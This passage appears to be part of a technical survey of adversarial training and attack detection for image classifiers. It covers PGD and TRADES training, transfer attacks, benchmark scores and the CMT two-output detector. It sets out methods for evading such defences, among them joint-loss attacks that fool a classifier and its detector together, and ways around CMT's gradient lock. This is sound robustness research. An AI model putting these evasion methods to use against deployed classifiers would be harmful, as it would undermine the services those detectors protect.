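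A third problem, robust overfitting, affects many-step training too. The network keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on held-out attacked images slowly falls. The trainer can tell the three problems apart by plotting accuracy on held-out images under both a one-step and a many-step attack.

| Problem | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Label leaking | accuracy rises above clean accuracy | accuracy stays low |
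| Catastrophic overfitting | accuracy stays high or jumps | accuracy collapses within about an epoch |
| Robust overfitting | accuracy may fall slowly | accuracy peaks, then falls slowly |

One-step training is least risky with small budgets. Mądry and colleagues explain that the loss is often close to linear within a small budget, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. With larger budgets, their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking with one-step training on ImageNet at 16/255, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 at 12/255 and 16/255.

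Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) chose ten PGD steps for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They warn that fewer than seven often lead to masked gradients unless the trainer takes special care, and they saw no significant benefit from more than ten. Fewer steps can be enough with a smaller perturbation budget. The four ImageNet models that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained with three-step PGD at 4/255, and the best is among the most robust available.

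### PGD training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network only on attacked images, which they generated using seven PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They ran the attack only once per batch because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch. They tested the network with attacks crafted on the network itself, on a separately trained copy and on a version trained only on clean images.

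| Attack | Crafted on the network itself | Crafted on a separate copy | Crafted on the undefended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not reported |

Clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained on clean images. Increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered the measured robust accuracy by 4.2 points, so a test that only repeats the training attack overstates robustness. Transfer tests can overstate it too, as the last column shows. The network classified 86% of images correctly when the attacker used an undefended substitute, but only 64.2% when the attacker used an adversarially trained copy.

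The network needs enough capacity to fit the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues found that some small MNIST networks gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD, but classified digits well when trained on clean images. A constant output during training can therefore mean that the network is too small for the perturbation budget, and the trainer should try a larger network before changing the loss.

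The perturbation budget ε used in training also limits what the defender can claim. Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and accuracy fell sharply just above that value but was as good or better at smaller ones. Kurakin and colleagues had found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, and they recommended drawing a random ε for each image. They used one-step attacks, however, so their advice may not apply to PGD training. Robustness under ℓ∞ does not guarantee robustness under ℓ2, so the defender has to test each separately.

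Gowal and colleagues' more recent recipe is a reasonable starting point. They use a WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, and train it for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images. They randomly crop and flip each image, then attack it in ten steps of 2/255. During training, they run a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images and keep the parameters with the highest robust accuracy, which guards against both kinds of overfitting. Over ten runs, this gave a clean accuracy of 84.85% and a robust accuracy of 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points in the latter. Beating this baseline by half a point in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a defence is better.

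### TRADES and the balance between clean and attacked images

PGD training uses only attacked images, which lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write several training methods as one formula with a weight β:

loss = L(x, y) + β · [ L(x′, y) − L(x, y) ]

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and β = 1 gives PGD training. With β = 1/2, the clean and attacked images count equally. In the toy example, their losses are 0.54 and 0.86, so the combined loss is 0.70. Kannan and colleagues preferred such a mixture on ImageNet because it helped keep clean accuracy high.

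TRADES, introduced by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues in 2019, replaces the difference in loss with a measure of how much the network's prediction changes:

loss = L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x + δ), p(x) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term penalises any change in the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right, so the attack inside the training loop maximises that change instead of the loss on the correct label.

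In the toy classifier, FGSM changes the probabilities of cat, dog and truck from (0.58, 0.35, 0.06) to (0.42, 0.52, 0.06). The divergence is about 0.06. With β = 6, a common setting, the second term adds about 0.34 to the clean loss of 0.54. A larger β makes predictions more stable but usually lowers clean accuracy. The defender therefore has to report β with the result, and should choose it on held-out images, not the test set.

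Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods on the same network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| PGD training, extra images | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES, extra images | 88.36% | 59.45% |

TRADES gained about one point of robust accuracy in both settings and lost between two and three points of clean accuracy. The gain is several times the spread between repeated runs of PGD training, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than the gain from extra images. Gowal and colleagues also tested MART, which weights misclassified images differently. One large MART network was 71.08% accurate under 20-step PGD but 60.63% accurate under their stronger attacks, a gap they attribute to a moderate form of gradient masking. A new training loss can therefore inflate accuracy on the trainer's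 own PGD test, even when every training image is adversarial.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) change the training objective. They aim to maximise the probability that the network withstands a perturbation drawn at random near the image. They use a lower bound on that probability to derive a scaled form of adversarial training, which weights each attacked example in proportion to exp(−c · loss), so that high-loss examples count for less. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 would receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The method suits someone worried about random disturbances. However, an attacker will look for the high-loss examples that it plays down, so a high probability of withstanding random perturbations does not establish a high robust accuracy.

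### Extra data, larger models and cost

For the extra images in the table, Gowal and colleagues used 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labelled them, and they made up half of every training batch. Robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points and clean accuracy by 6.1, so more data is one of the few changes that improve both. Gowal and colleagues also found that the way images were extracted from the collection could have a significant effect.

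When suitable extra images aren't available, a diffusion model can generate them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on such images and reported a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 without any outside dataset. Comparisons between defences need to use the same training data, because otherwise a gain from half a million extra images may be attributed to a new output layer.

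Larger networks also help, though less. Replacing Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, with a WRN-34-20, which has 186 million, raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.91%. Gowal and colleagues improved on this by combining a network of 267 million parameters with a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the parameters during training. Their best models reached 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them. Weight averaging adds almost no computation, and without extra data it helped about as much as TRADES did.

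Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes a manageable amount of compute. Gowal and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 in about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores, and other researchers train comparable networks on a single graphics card. ImageNet requires much more compute. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-101 with 30 attack steps on 128 GPUs for 38 hours, or almost 4,900 GPU-hours. The two-step method in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* took about two days on eight GPUs, or roughly 400 GPU-hours.

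The expense helps to explain why early attempts on ImageNet looked hopeless. Kurakin and colleagues tried iterative attacks during training in 2016 and gained nothing. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues trained on a mix of clean and attacked images for about six days on 53 machines, but accuracy was only 3.9% under the strongest of their white-box attacks. Later that year, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 that reached 49.7% under ten-step PGD. A failed attempt at adversarial training may therefore be due to the implementation, although the comparison does not show which change mattered most, because the networks, the number of training steps and the test attacks all differed.

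### Which wrong class the training attack should aim for

Adversarial training normally uses a non-targeted attack, because the inner problem of the min-max objective is to raise the loss on the correct label. Some researchers instead push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) compared the two choices on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy.

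| Training | Robust accuracy, non-targeted PGD in training | Robust accuracy, random-target PGD in training | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.52% | 45.94% | almost +3 points |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 52.32% | +1.07 points |

Random targets lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by 5.58 points, far more than the usual variation between runs. The 0.76-point drop with TRADES is less certain. The same trade-off appeared in Levi and Kontorovich's own method, which splits each class into a clean and an attacked half. Training with non-targeted attacks gave 44.13% robust accuracy and 92.18% clean accuracy, while random targets gave 40.08% and 95.01%. They chose random targets for this method because they expected more varied examples to help the network learn the new attacked classes, and because a non-targeted attack could move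 an image towards the attacked half of its own class.

The toy classifier suggests why random targets are weaker. A step from cat towards truck produces the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) and lowers the loss on cat from 0.54 to 0.50, so the attack has made the training example easier. The step still changes the predicted probabilities, so the divergence that TRADES measures is about 0.03, roughly half of what the non-targeted step produces. This may be why TRADES lost less in the experiment, though Levi and Kontorovich did not test that explanation.

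Targeted attacks can be stronger than non-targeted ones if the attacker tries every wrong class in turn and keeps the most harmful result. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 61.10% under non-targeted PGD and 56.30% under this exhaustive targeted attack. Targeting only one class is weaker because that class may be far away. Trying every class takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, which is too much computation for a training loop.

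*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) claims that targeted attacks are weaker in general than non-targeted ones. Its evidence is that the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the non-targeted version brought it below 9%. But the targeted attack normally reaches its chosen class nearly every time on undefended networks, so the small drop more likely reflects the settings of that test.

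Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, in both training and testing, because a non-targeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of dog to a very similar one, which they did not consider a meaningful error. Xie and colleagues followed the same protocol, with random targets in both stages. Kurakin and colleagues used random or least likely targets for a different reason, to avoid label leaking in one-step training.

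*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) objects that advice about which attacks to report does not carry over to training. A defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands non-targeted attacks, and training on attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class no longer solves the min-max problem. The paper examines logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues added to adversarial training to penalise differences between the logits for a clean image and its attacked version. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy at 16/255 with it, using at most ten attack steps.

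Engstrom and colleagues used attacks of up to 1,000 steps to reduce the network's accuracy to 0.6% under targeted attack and 0.1% under non-targeted attack. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the models they had released, but said that their published figures came from unreleased models. Random targets alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the network failed against random targets too. Engstrom and colleagues found that the network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded.

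Xie and colleagues' results hold up better, although they also depend on the number of attack steps. Their best network, which includes layers that smooth out noise in its internal features, was 55.7% accurate against a ten-step attack and 42.6% accurate against a 2,000-step one. Any wrong answer counted as a failure, but the attack aimed for a random class out of 1,000, so these figures probably overstate the network's accuracy against an attacker who will accept any error.

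The argument about dog breeds does not apply to a non-targeted defence, because confusing two breeds counts as a success for the attacker, so the training attack should be non-targeted. If the trainer needs a target to avoid label leaking, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* offers the compromise of aiming at the most confusing wrong class. This keeps the attack near the closest decision boundary, where a non-targeted attacker would also look.

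### Training against transferred attacks

A defender who expects only black-box attackers can train on adversarial examples from other networks. Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training for this purpose in 2017. The trainer first prepares several fixed networks, then trains a new network on adversarial examples crafted on itself and on the fixed networks, switching between the fixed networks as training proceeds. Because the fixed networks do not change, the new network cannot weaken their examples by masking its own gradients. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) describes the method as a way to improve the black-box robustness of adversarial training.

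The resulting ImageNet network had an accuracy of 66.6% under the transferred attacks in the original evaluation. Kannan and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 47.1% with examples from their own logit-pairing network, using an iterative attack towards random classes. They suspect that these examples transferred better because their substitute had been trained on many-step attacks, whereas the original substitutes had been trained on attacks with one or two steps. Swin-B's 78.5% transfer rate in the previous section's tests fits this explanation. A white-box attack reduced the ensemble-trained network's accuracy to 1.3%, so its protection depended on keeping the model secret.

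Logit pairing did not give the new substitute lasting robustness, as Engstrom and colleagues showed for the released models, but adversarial examples generated from the substitute were still effective against another defence. The evaluator should therefore include adversarially trained substitutes even if stronger attacks have since broken them.

In *PubDef*, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker crafts adversarial examples on public models, which anyone can download, and sends them to a private one. They treat the attacker's choice of public model and attack as a move in a game, and train the private network on examples transferred from a small selection of public models. They tested the defence with 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, PubDef had an accuracy of 62% under the strongest of these transfer attacks, compared with 36% for the best white-box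 adversarially trained model. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 78%, two points below an undefended network's.

PubDef loses less clean accuracy because it is designed for a narrower range of attacks. The 62% figure does not measure robustness to an attacker who obtains the parameters, and the tests with public models do not show how well PubDef resists an attacker who trains a close copy from the model's outputs. A defender who might face either attacker should use PGD training or TRADES as the baseline.

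### The best current scores and their cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench in July 2026. The leaderboard's most robust models were the following.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

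MeanSparse is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Both models date from 2024, and the leaderboard contained nothing newer. The best model that Reznik and colleagues tested, also a Swin-L, had a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%. They used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points either way, so the two ImageNet results are effectively equal. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget and a quarter of the 16/255 that Kannan and Xie used, so scores from different settings are not comparable.

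Bunzel's main concern is the clean accuracy that robust models lose. Papers usually report the clean accuracy of the defended network but not that of an undefended one. *VanillaBench* therefore compares each robust model with the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset and with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to a matched architecture |
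|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The matched comparison better measures how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since the other comparison also reflects differences in architecture and training data. It is still approximate, because for 94 of the 184 matched models Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact network and used that of a related one. The most robust models lose less than the average, but their clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points below on ImageNet.

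Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends partly on how often attacks occur. The average robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ group has a clean accuracy of 87.5% and a robust accuracy of 53.4%. A matched ordinary model would have a clean accuracy of about 95% and, under a strong attack, close to 0%. If every error is equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 12% of inputs are attacks. A defender who expects far fewer attacks needs to show that a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, or find a defence that reduces clean accuracy less.

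## Adding a second output that must agree with the first

An adversarially trained network still misclassifies some attacked images, and it gives no warning when it does. In collaborative multi-task training (CMT), Wang and colleagues detect attacks by adding a second output, trained to predict a fixed partner for each class. A clean picture of a cat might produce "cat" from the main output and "airplane" from the second. The system rejects any input whose two outputs are not partners. To turn "cat" into "dog" unnoticed, an attacker has to change the main output to "dog" and the second output to the partner of "dog".

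The method exists in two versions. Wang, Li and colleagues described the first in *Defensive Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018). A journal accepted the second in 2020, after the researchers redesigned one component and replaced some of the experiments. These differences affect how reliable several of the results are.

### Building the Classmap

A class and its partner form a label pair, and the table of all the pairs is the Classmap. The defender chooses the partners by attacking an ordinary classifier and recording where the attacked images end up:

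1. Train a classifier F on clean images.
2. For each class i, craft non-targeted FGSM examples from the training images of that class.
3. Run these examples through F and average the probabilities: pᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σ F(x′), where Nᵢ is the number of examples.
4. Pair class i with the class that has the smallest value in pᵢ, leaving out i itself.
5. Store the pair in the Classmap.

The exclusion in step 4 is necessary because a successful attack can push the average for the true class below all the others. The formula in the 2018 version selects the largest value, although the text describes the partner as the least likely class. The accepted version's formula selects the smallest value.

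Suppose a classifier has four classes and the attack produces these averages.

| Attacked class | cat | dog | truck | airplane | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | airplane |
| dog | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.10 | truck |
| truck | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | dog |
| airplane | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.33 | cat |

Attacked cats mostly become dogs and hardly ever airplanes, so airplane is the partner of cat.

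The selection rule can give two classes the same partner. If the two smallest values in the cat row changed places, for example, truck would be the partner of both cat and dog. An attack that changed the first output from "cat" to "dog" and left the second unchanged would then produce a valid pair, and the system would accept it. Similar classes are the most likely to share a partner because they tend to be far from the same classes, and they are also the ones that non-targeted attacks confuse most often. A defender should therefore require every class to have a different partner, or at least check that commonly confused classes do.

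### Training the two outputs

Both outputs read the network's last hidden layer. In the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, this layer has 512 units, so a second output for ten classes adds only 5,130 parameters. The training loss has three weighted parts:

loss = 0.4 · L(x, y) + 0.4 · L(x′, y) + 0.2 · ½ [ L₂(x, r) − L₂(x′, r) ]

Here x is the clean image, x′ its attacked version, y the correct class and r the partner of y. L is the cross-entropy loss of the main output and L₂ that of the second. The first two parts are ordinary adversarial training with equal weight on clean and attacked images. The last part trains the second output to predict r on the clean image and, because of the minus sign, not to predict it on the attacked one. The aim is for the main output to change little under attack and the second to change easily.

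For example, suppose the main output gives cat a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one, while the second output gives airplane 0.7 and 0.4. The loss is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.1 × (0.36 − 0.92), or about 0.31. If the second output's probability for airplane on the attacked image falls to 0.01, the loss drops to about −0.06, and it keeps falling without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training can therefore go on lowering the loss without improving the main output, so it is safer to cap the last term.

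CMT generates its attacked images with FGSM and recomputes them as the network changes. It therefore has the problems of one-step training, including label leaking and gradient masking. The loss would work equally well with PGD examples, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking an input

With the example Classmap, a picture of a cat can produce several results.

| Input | Main output | Second output | Partner in the Classmap | Decision |
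|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat | airplane | airplane | accept as cat |
| Attacked, main output moved | dog | airplane | truck | reject |
| Attacked, both outputs moved | dog | truck | truck | accept as dog |
| Attacked, second output moved | cat | dog | airplane | reject |

The attacker succeeds only in the third row. In the fourth row, the system rejects an image it had classified correctly. This is safe, but it means the attacker can still stop legitimate pictures from getting an answer.

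How often the case in the third row occurs depends on how independent the two outputs are. They share every layer except the last, so an attack that makes the shared features look like those of a dog could easily produce "dog" and "truck" together. Only the subtracted term in the loss discourages this.

The published figures for clean images suggest that the two outputs tend to go wrong together. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy for the defended network, which means about 2,350 mistakes on 10,000 images. The detector rejected only 392 images. Even if all of those were mistakes, the two outputs still matched on at least 1,958 misclassified images, or 83% of the mistakes. The second output is therefore a poor check on ordinary errors, and it can detect attacks only to the extent that they disturb the features in a way that ordinary errors do not.

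### Why confident attacks land in different classes

Wang and colleagues built the Classmap with FGSM but expected it to work against other attacks, because the attacks they compared shared a pattern of wrong classes near the decision boundary. That pattern changed at high confidence, such as κ = 40.

A linear classifier shows why this can happen. To give wrong class j a lead of κ over the true class, the attacker needs a perturbation of length

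(gⱼ + κ) / sⱼ

where gⱼ is the gap between the two logits at the start and sⱼ is how fast that gap closes per unit of distance. Suppose one wrong class has a gap of 0.5 and a speed of 2, and another has a gap of 2.5 and a speed of 5. At κ = 0 the distances are 0.25 and 0.5, so the attack goes to the class with the smaller gap. At κ = 40 they are about 20 and 8.5, and the attack goes to the other one. The order changes at κ = 0.83.

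Attacks that stop at the boundary all look for the class closest to the original image, so they mostly agree. Cats are also confused with dogs, and Hou and colleagues found that more than 40% of attacked cats were classified as dogs. A high-confidence attack moves the image much further, so the starting gap hardly matters and the result depends on which logit the attack can raise fastest. A large FGSM step departs from the pattern because it follows the gradient at the original image in a straight line and can pass through the nearest wrong class into another.

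Wang and colleagues argue that this difference lets the detector recognise high-confidence examples, because their second outputs will mostly differ from those of low-confidence examples. However, their comparison recorded the classes the ordinary classifier assigned to the images, while the detector depends on the second output. The direct evidence for the detector is its measured recall.

The pattern also depends on how the network was trained. Hou and colleagues' form of adversarial training, which puts more weight on easily confused classes, reduced the share of attacked dog images labelled as cats from over 40% to 30.6%. A Classmap built from an undefended network may therefore not be accurate for a defended one. The second output can still learn the pairs, but a class's partner may no longer be the class that attacks reach least often.

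### Results against transferred attacks

The main test used adversarial examples crafted on separate, undefended substitute networks. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 successful examples per attack and compared CMT with standard adversarial training. The attacks included the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which calculates how strongly each pixel affects the outputs and changes the most influential pixels. Another was IGS, an iterative form of FGSM, run here for up to 100 steps.

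| Attack | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, CMT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.7% | 84.2% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| IGS | 81.3% | 79.5% | 75.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepFool | 88.1% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| JSMA | 85.3% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 67.1% | 64.2% | 65.9% |

On average, CMT gains 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and loses 0.5 on MNIST. With 1,000 examples per attack, a difference of less than about 3.5 points between two accuracies near 80% could easily be due to chance. Only two differences exceed that, a gain of 5.0 points against IGS on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 4.0 against JSMA on MNIST. Wang and colleagues describe the two methods as "on par". The table gives little support to their argument that training on label pairs would push the decision boundaries further away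 and so make the main output harder to fool.

The test was also easy, because the substitutes had no defence, and examples from adversarially trained substitutes usually transfer better to adversarially trained networks. The baseline was one-step adversarial training, so the table does not show whether CMT would add anything to PGD training or TRADES. However, the FGSM step on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, so small perturbations do not explain the accuracies of around 80%.

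Both methods fail against the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40. The listed ℓ2 distortions for this attack are 32.05 on MNIST and 30.18 on CIFAR-10, compared with between 3.69 and 5.69 for the other attacks. These two figures are probably squared lengths, because an MNIST image has 784 values between 0 and 1, so no perturbation of it can be longer than 28. The actual lengths would then be about 5.7 and 5.5, roughly the same as for FGSM. If so, an attacker can defeat the main output without a larger perturbation, just by using a better search.

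The abstract of the accepted version claims up to 96.3% accuracy on black-box examples, which is higher than any figure in this table, where CMT reaches at most 89.3%. The 2018 version reports 96.3% for DeepFool on MNIST. Its test set included examples that had failed to fool the undefended network, so that network was already 34.1% accurate on the set. The 2018 version also used an FGSM step of 0.1 on MNIST instead of 0.3. The abstract's claim to detect up to 98.7% of high-confidence examples has a similar problem, because the 2018 version lists that rate for FGSM examples on MNIST, which are not high-confidence examples. The accepted version's table is the better source for citing CMT's results.

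The 2018 CIFAR-10 results better reflect the practical gain because they include the failed examples. CMT raised accuracy from 61.6% to 68.6% under FGSM, from 50.2% to 62.5% under IGS and from 63.8% to 71.3% under DeepFool.

### Detecting high-confidence attacks

Since the main output fails against high-confidence examples, the defence depends on rejecting them. For each of several values of κ, Wang and colleagues mixed 1,000 Carlini-Wagner examples from the substitutes with 1,000 clean images. Precision and recall both rose with κ. Above κ = 30, precision exceeded 80% and recall exceeded 70% on both datasets.

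The main output kept the attacker's success rate below 40% only when κ was less than 10, and the detector reached 70% recall only when κ was above 30. An attacker can choose a value between 10 and 30, where neither part of the defence performs that well. Wang and colleagues report the two rates separately, so the share of these examples that would both receive a wrong label and pass the detector is unknown. At κ = 40 on CIFAR-10, where the main output is right only 4.5% of the time, a recall of 70% would let roughly 30% of the attacks succeed.

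They also compared CMT at κ = 40 with two other detectors. LID measures how an input's internal features are spread relative to its neighbours, and DeepFense checks each input with several additional models. The comparison uses the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked input higher than a random clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Dataset | CMT | LID | DeepFense |
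|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.901 | 0.926 |

CMT has the highest AUC on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on MNIST. These AUCs come from a separate logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which Wang and colleagues trained to tell clean from attacked inputs using the second output's probabilities. They used the regression because an AUC requires a score, and the Classmap check gives only a yes or no. The AUCs show that the second output contains information about attacks, but not that comparing it with a table is the best way to use that information. A defender who has the resources to train on adversarial examples might do better with the regression, which also has an adjustable threshold.

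### False alarms in use

On 10,000 clean images, the detector wrongly rejected 0.09% on MNIST and 3.92% on CIFAR-10. If a share b of inputs are attacks, and the detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

r·b / [ r·b + f·(1 − b) ]

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacks. With 70% recall, the CIFAR-10 detector catches 70 attacks. It also rejects 3.92% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 3,916. About 1 in 57 of its 3,986 alarms is real. A person who reviewed every rejected image would spend almost all of their time on ordinary pictures. Without review, the service would refuse nearly 4,000 legitimate requests to stop 70 attacks. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.07%. The MNIST detector comes close and would raise about 90 false alarms.

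The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 5% of 100,000 inputs were attacks, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch 3,500 of them and reject 3,724 clean images, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. But the 70% recall is for attacks with a confidence κ above 30, and the detector would probably catch a smaller share of attacks with a lower κ.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false-alarm rates around one in a hundred, and that few reach one in a thousand. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends calculating the AUC only over tolerable false-alarm rates. This advice applies to CMT because its AUC of 0.947 summarises all thresholds,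 including many that no service could use.

Newer detectors that compare two answers can still have this problem. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) classifies an image by finding the class whose average features are nearest to the image's own, once with a measure that responds to many small changes and once with a measure that responds to a few large ones. It rejects the image if the two measures choose different classes. On CIFAR-10 it achieved a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97. If half the test inputs were attacks, those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%, and at one attack per thousand inputs only about 2% of the alarms would be real. With the same share of attacks in the test set, the false-alarm rate for a larger model on Tiny-ImageNet, where precision was 0.71, would be about 38%.

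KoALA needs no adversarial examples for training. It comes with a proof that no perturbation can make both measures give the same wrong class, provided that the attack moves the features by no more than a limited amount and the class averages are far enough apart. An attacker's changes to the image are limited only by the pixel budget, so the guarantee covers an input only if the defender can show that this budget keeps the features within the required limit.

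*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) raises far fewer false alarms. It attaches a detector to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The detector averages three scores calculated from CLIP's internal features and compares the average with a threshold. A separately trained linear classifier must then confirm any alarm. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks at 3/255 and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean ImageNet pictures. In the example service, it would raise about 127 alarms, 100 of them real.

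CMT raises an alarm whenever its outputs disagree, so an error by either output on a clean image can cause a false alarm, whereas VoteAlign raises one only when both of its tests indicate an attack. In ten repetitions, adding the confirmation step cut false alarms by 62%, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. VoteAlign's threshold also lets the defender use clean images to set a target for false alarms, which the Classmap check does not allow. However, all the attacks in this evaluation targeted only the classifier, so it did not test attackers who also try to avoid the alarm.

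### The joint-loss attack

CMT's detector has to face that attacker too, and Wang and colleagues designed the attack themselves. The attacker picks a wrong class t, looks up its partner t′ and minimises a loss on both outputs:

η · L(x′, t) + (1 − η) · L₂(x′, t′)

The weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how much each output's loss counts in the attack. In the example Classmap, an attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog uses t = dog and t′ = truck. If the main output gives dog a probability of 0.52 and the second gives truck 0.10, the two losses are 0.65 and 2.30. With η = 0.5, most of the total loss comes from the second output, so the search mainly reduces that loss. A non-targeted attacker can try every label pair except the true one and keep the one that needs the smallest perturbation.

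Wang and colleagues concede that this attack defeats the two-output network as described so far. The same approach had already broken MagNet, using a loss that also combined the classifier with the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors and concluded that the properties those detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

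The attacker has to know the label pairs, which Wang and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They imagine the attacker discovering the pairs by feeding large numbers of adversarial examples through the protected model. A few clean images of each class would reveal the whole Classmap more easily, because the defender trained the second output to predict the partner label on clean images. Anyone who can calculate gradients through that output can also read its predictions, so the defender should treat the Classmap as public.

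### The gradient lock

To stop the joint-loss attack, Wang and colleagues add a component that they call a gradient lock. It combines the two sets of logits, Z from the main output and Z′ from the second, into a new set:

Z* = a ⊙ (Z + Z′)

Here a is a list with one entry for each class, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Each entry of a is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the system draws a new list for every batch. The system then takes its answer from Z* instead of Z and compares it with the second output.

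The lock interferes with the attack because a zero in the list removes the gradient for that class. If p = 0.3, the attacker gets a useful gradient for the target class through Z* on only three steps in ten. Wang and colleagues replace the random gradient with its average value, p, during training so that the defender does not have the same problem. They assume that the attacker does not know p and cannot remove the lock when calculating gradients, since a real attacker cannot alter the victim's model. But an attacker who has the parameters can alter their own copy and send only the finished image to the victim. The attacker can also average the gradient over many draws of the list, an obvious response that any current test of the lock has to include.

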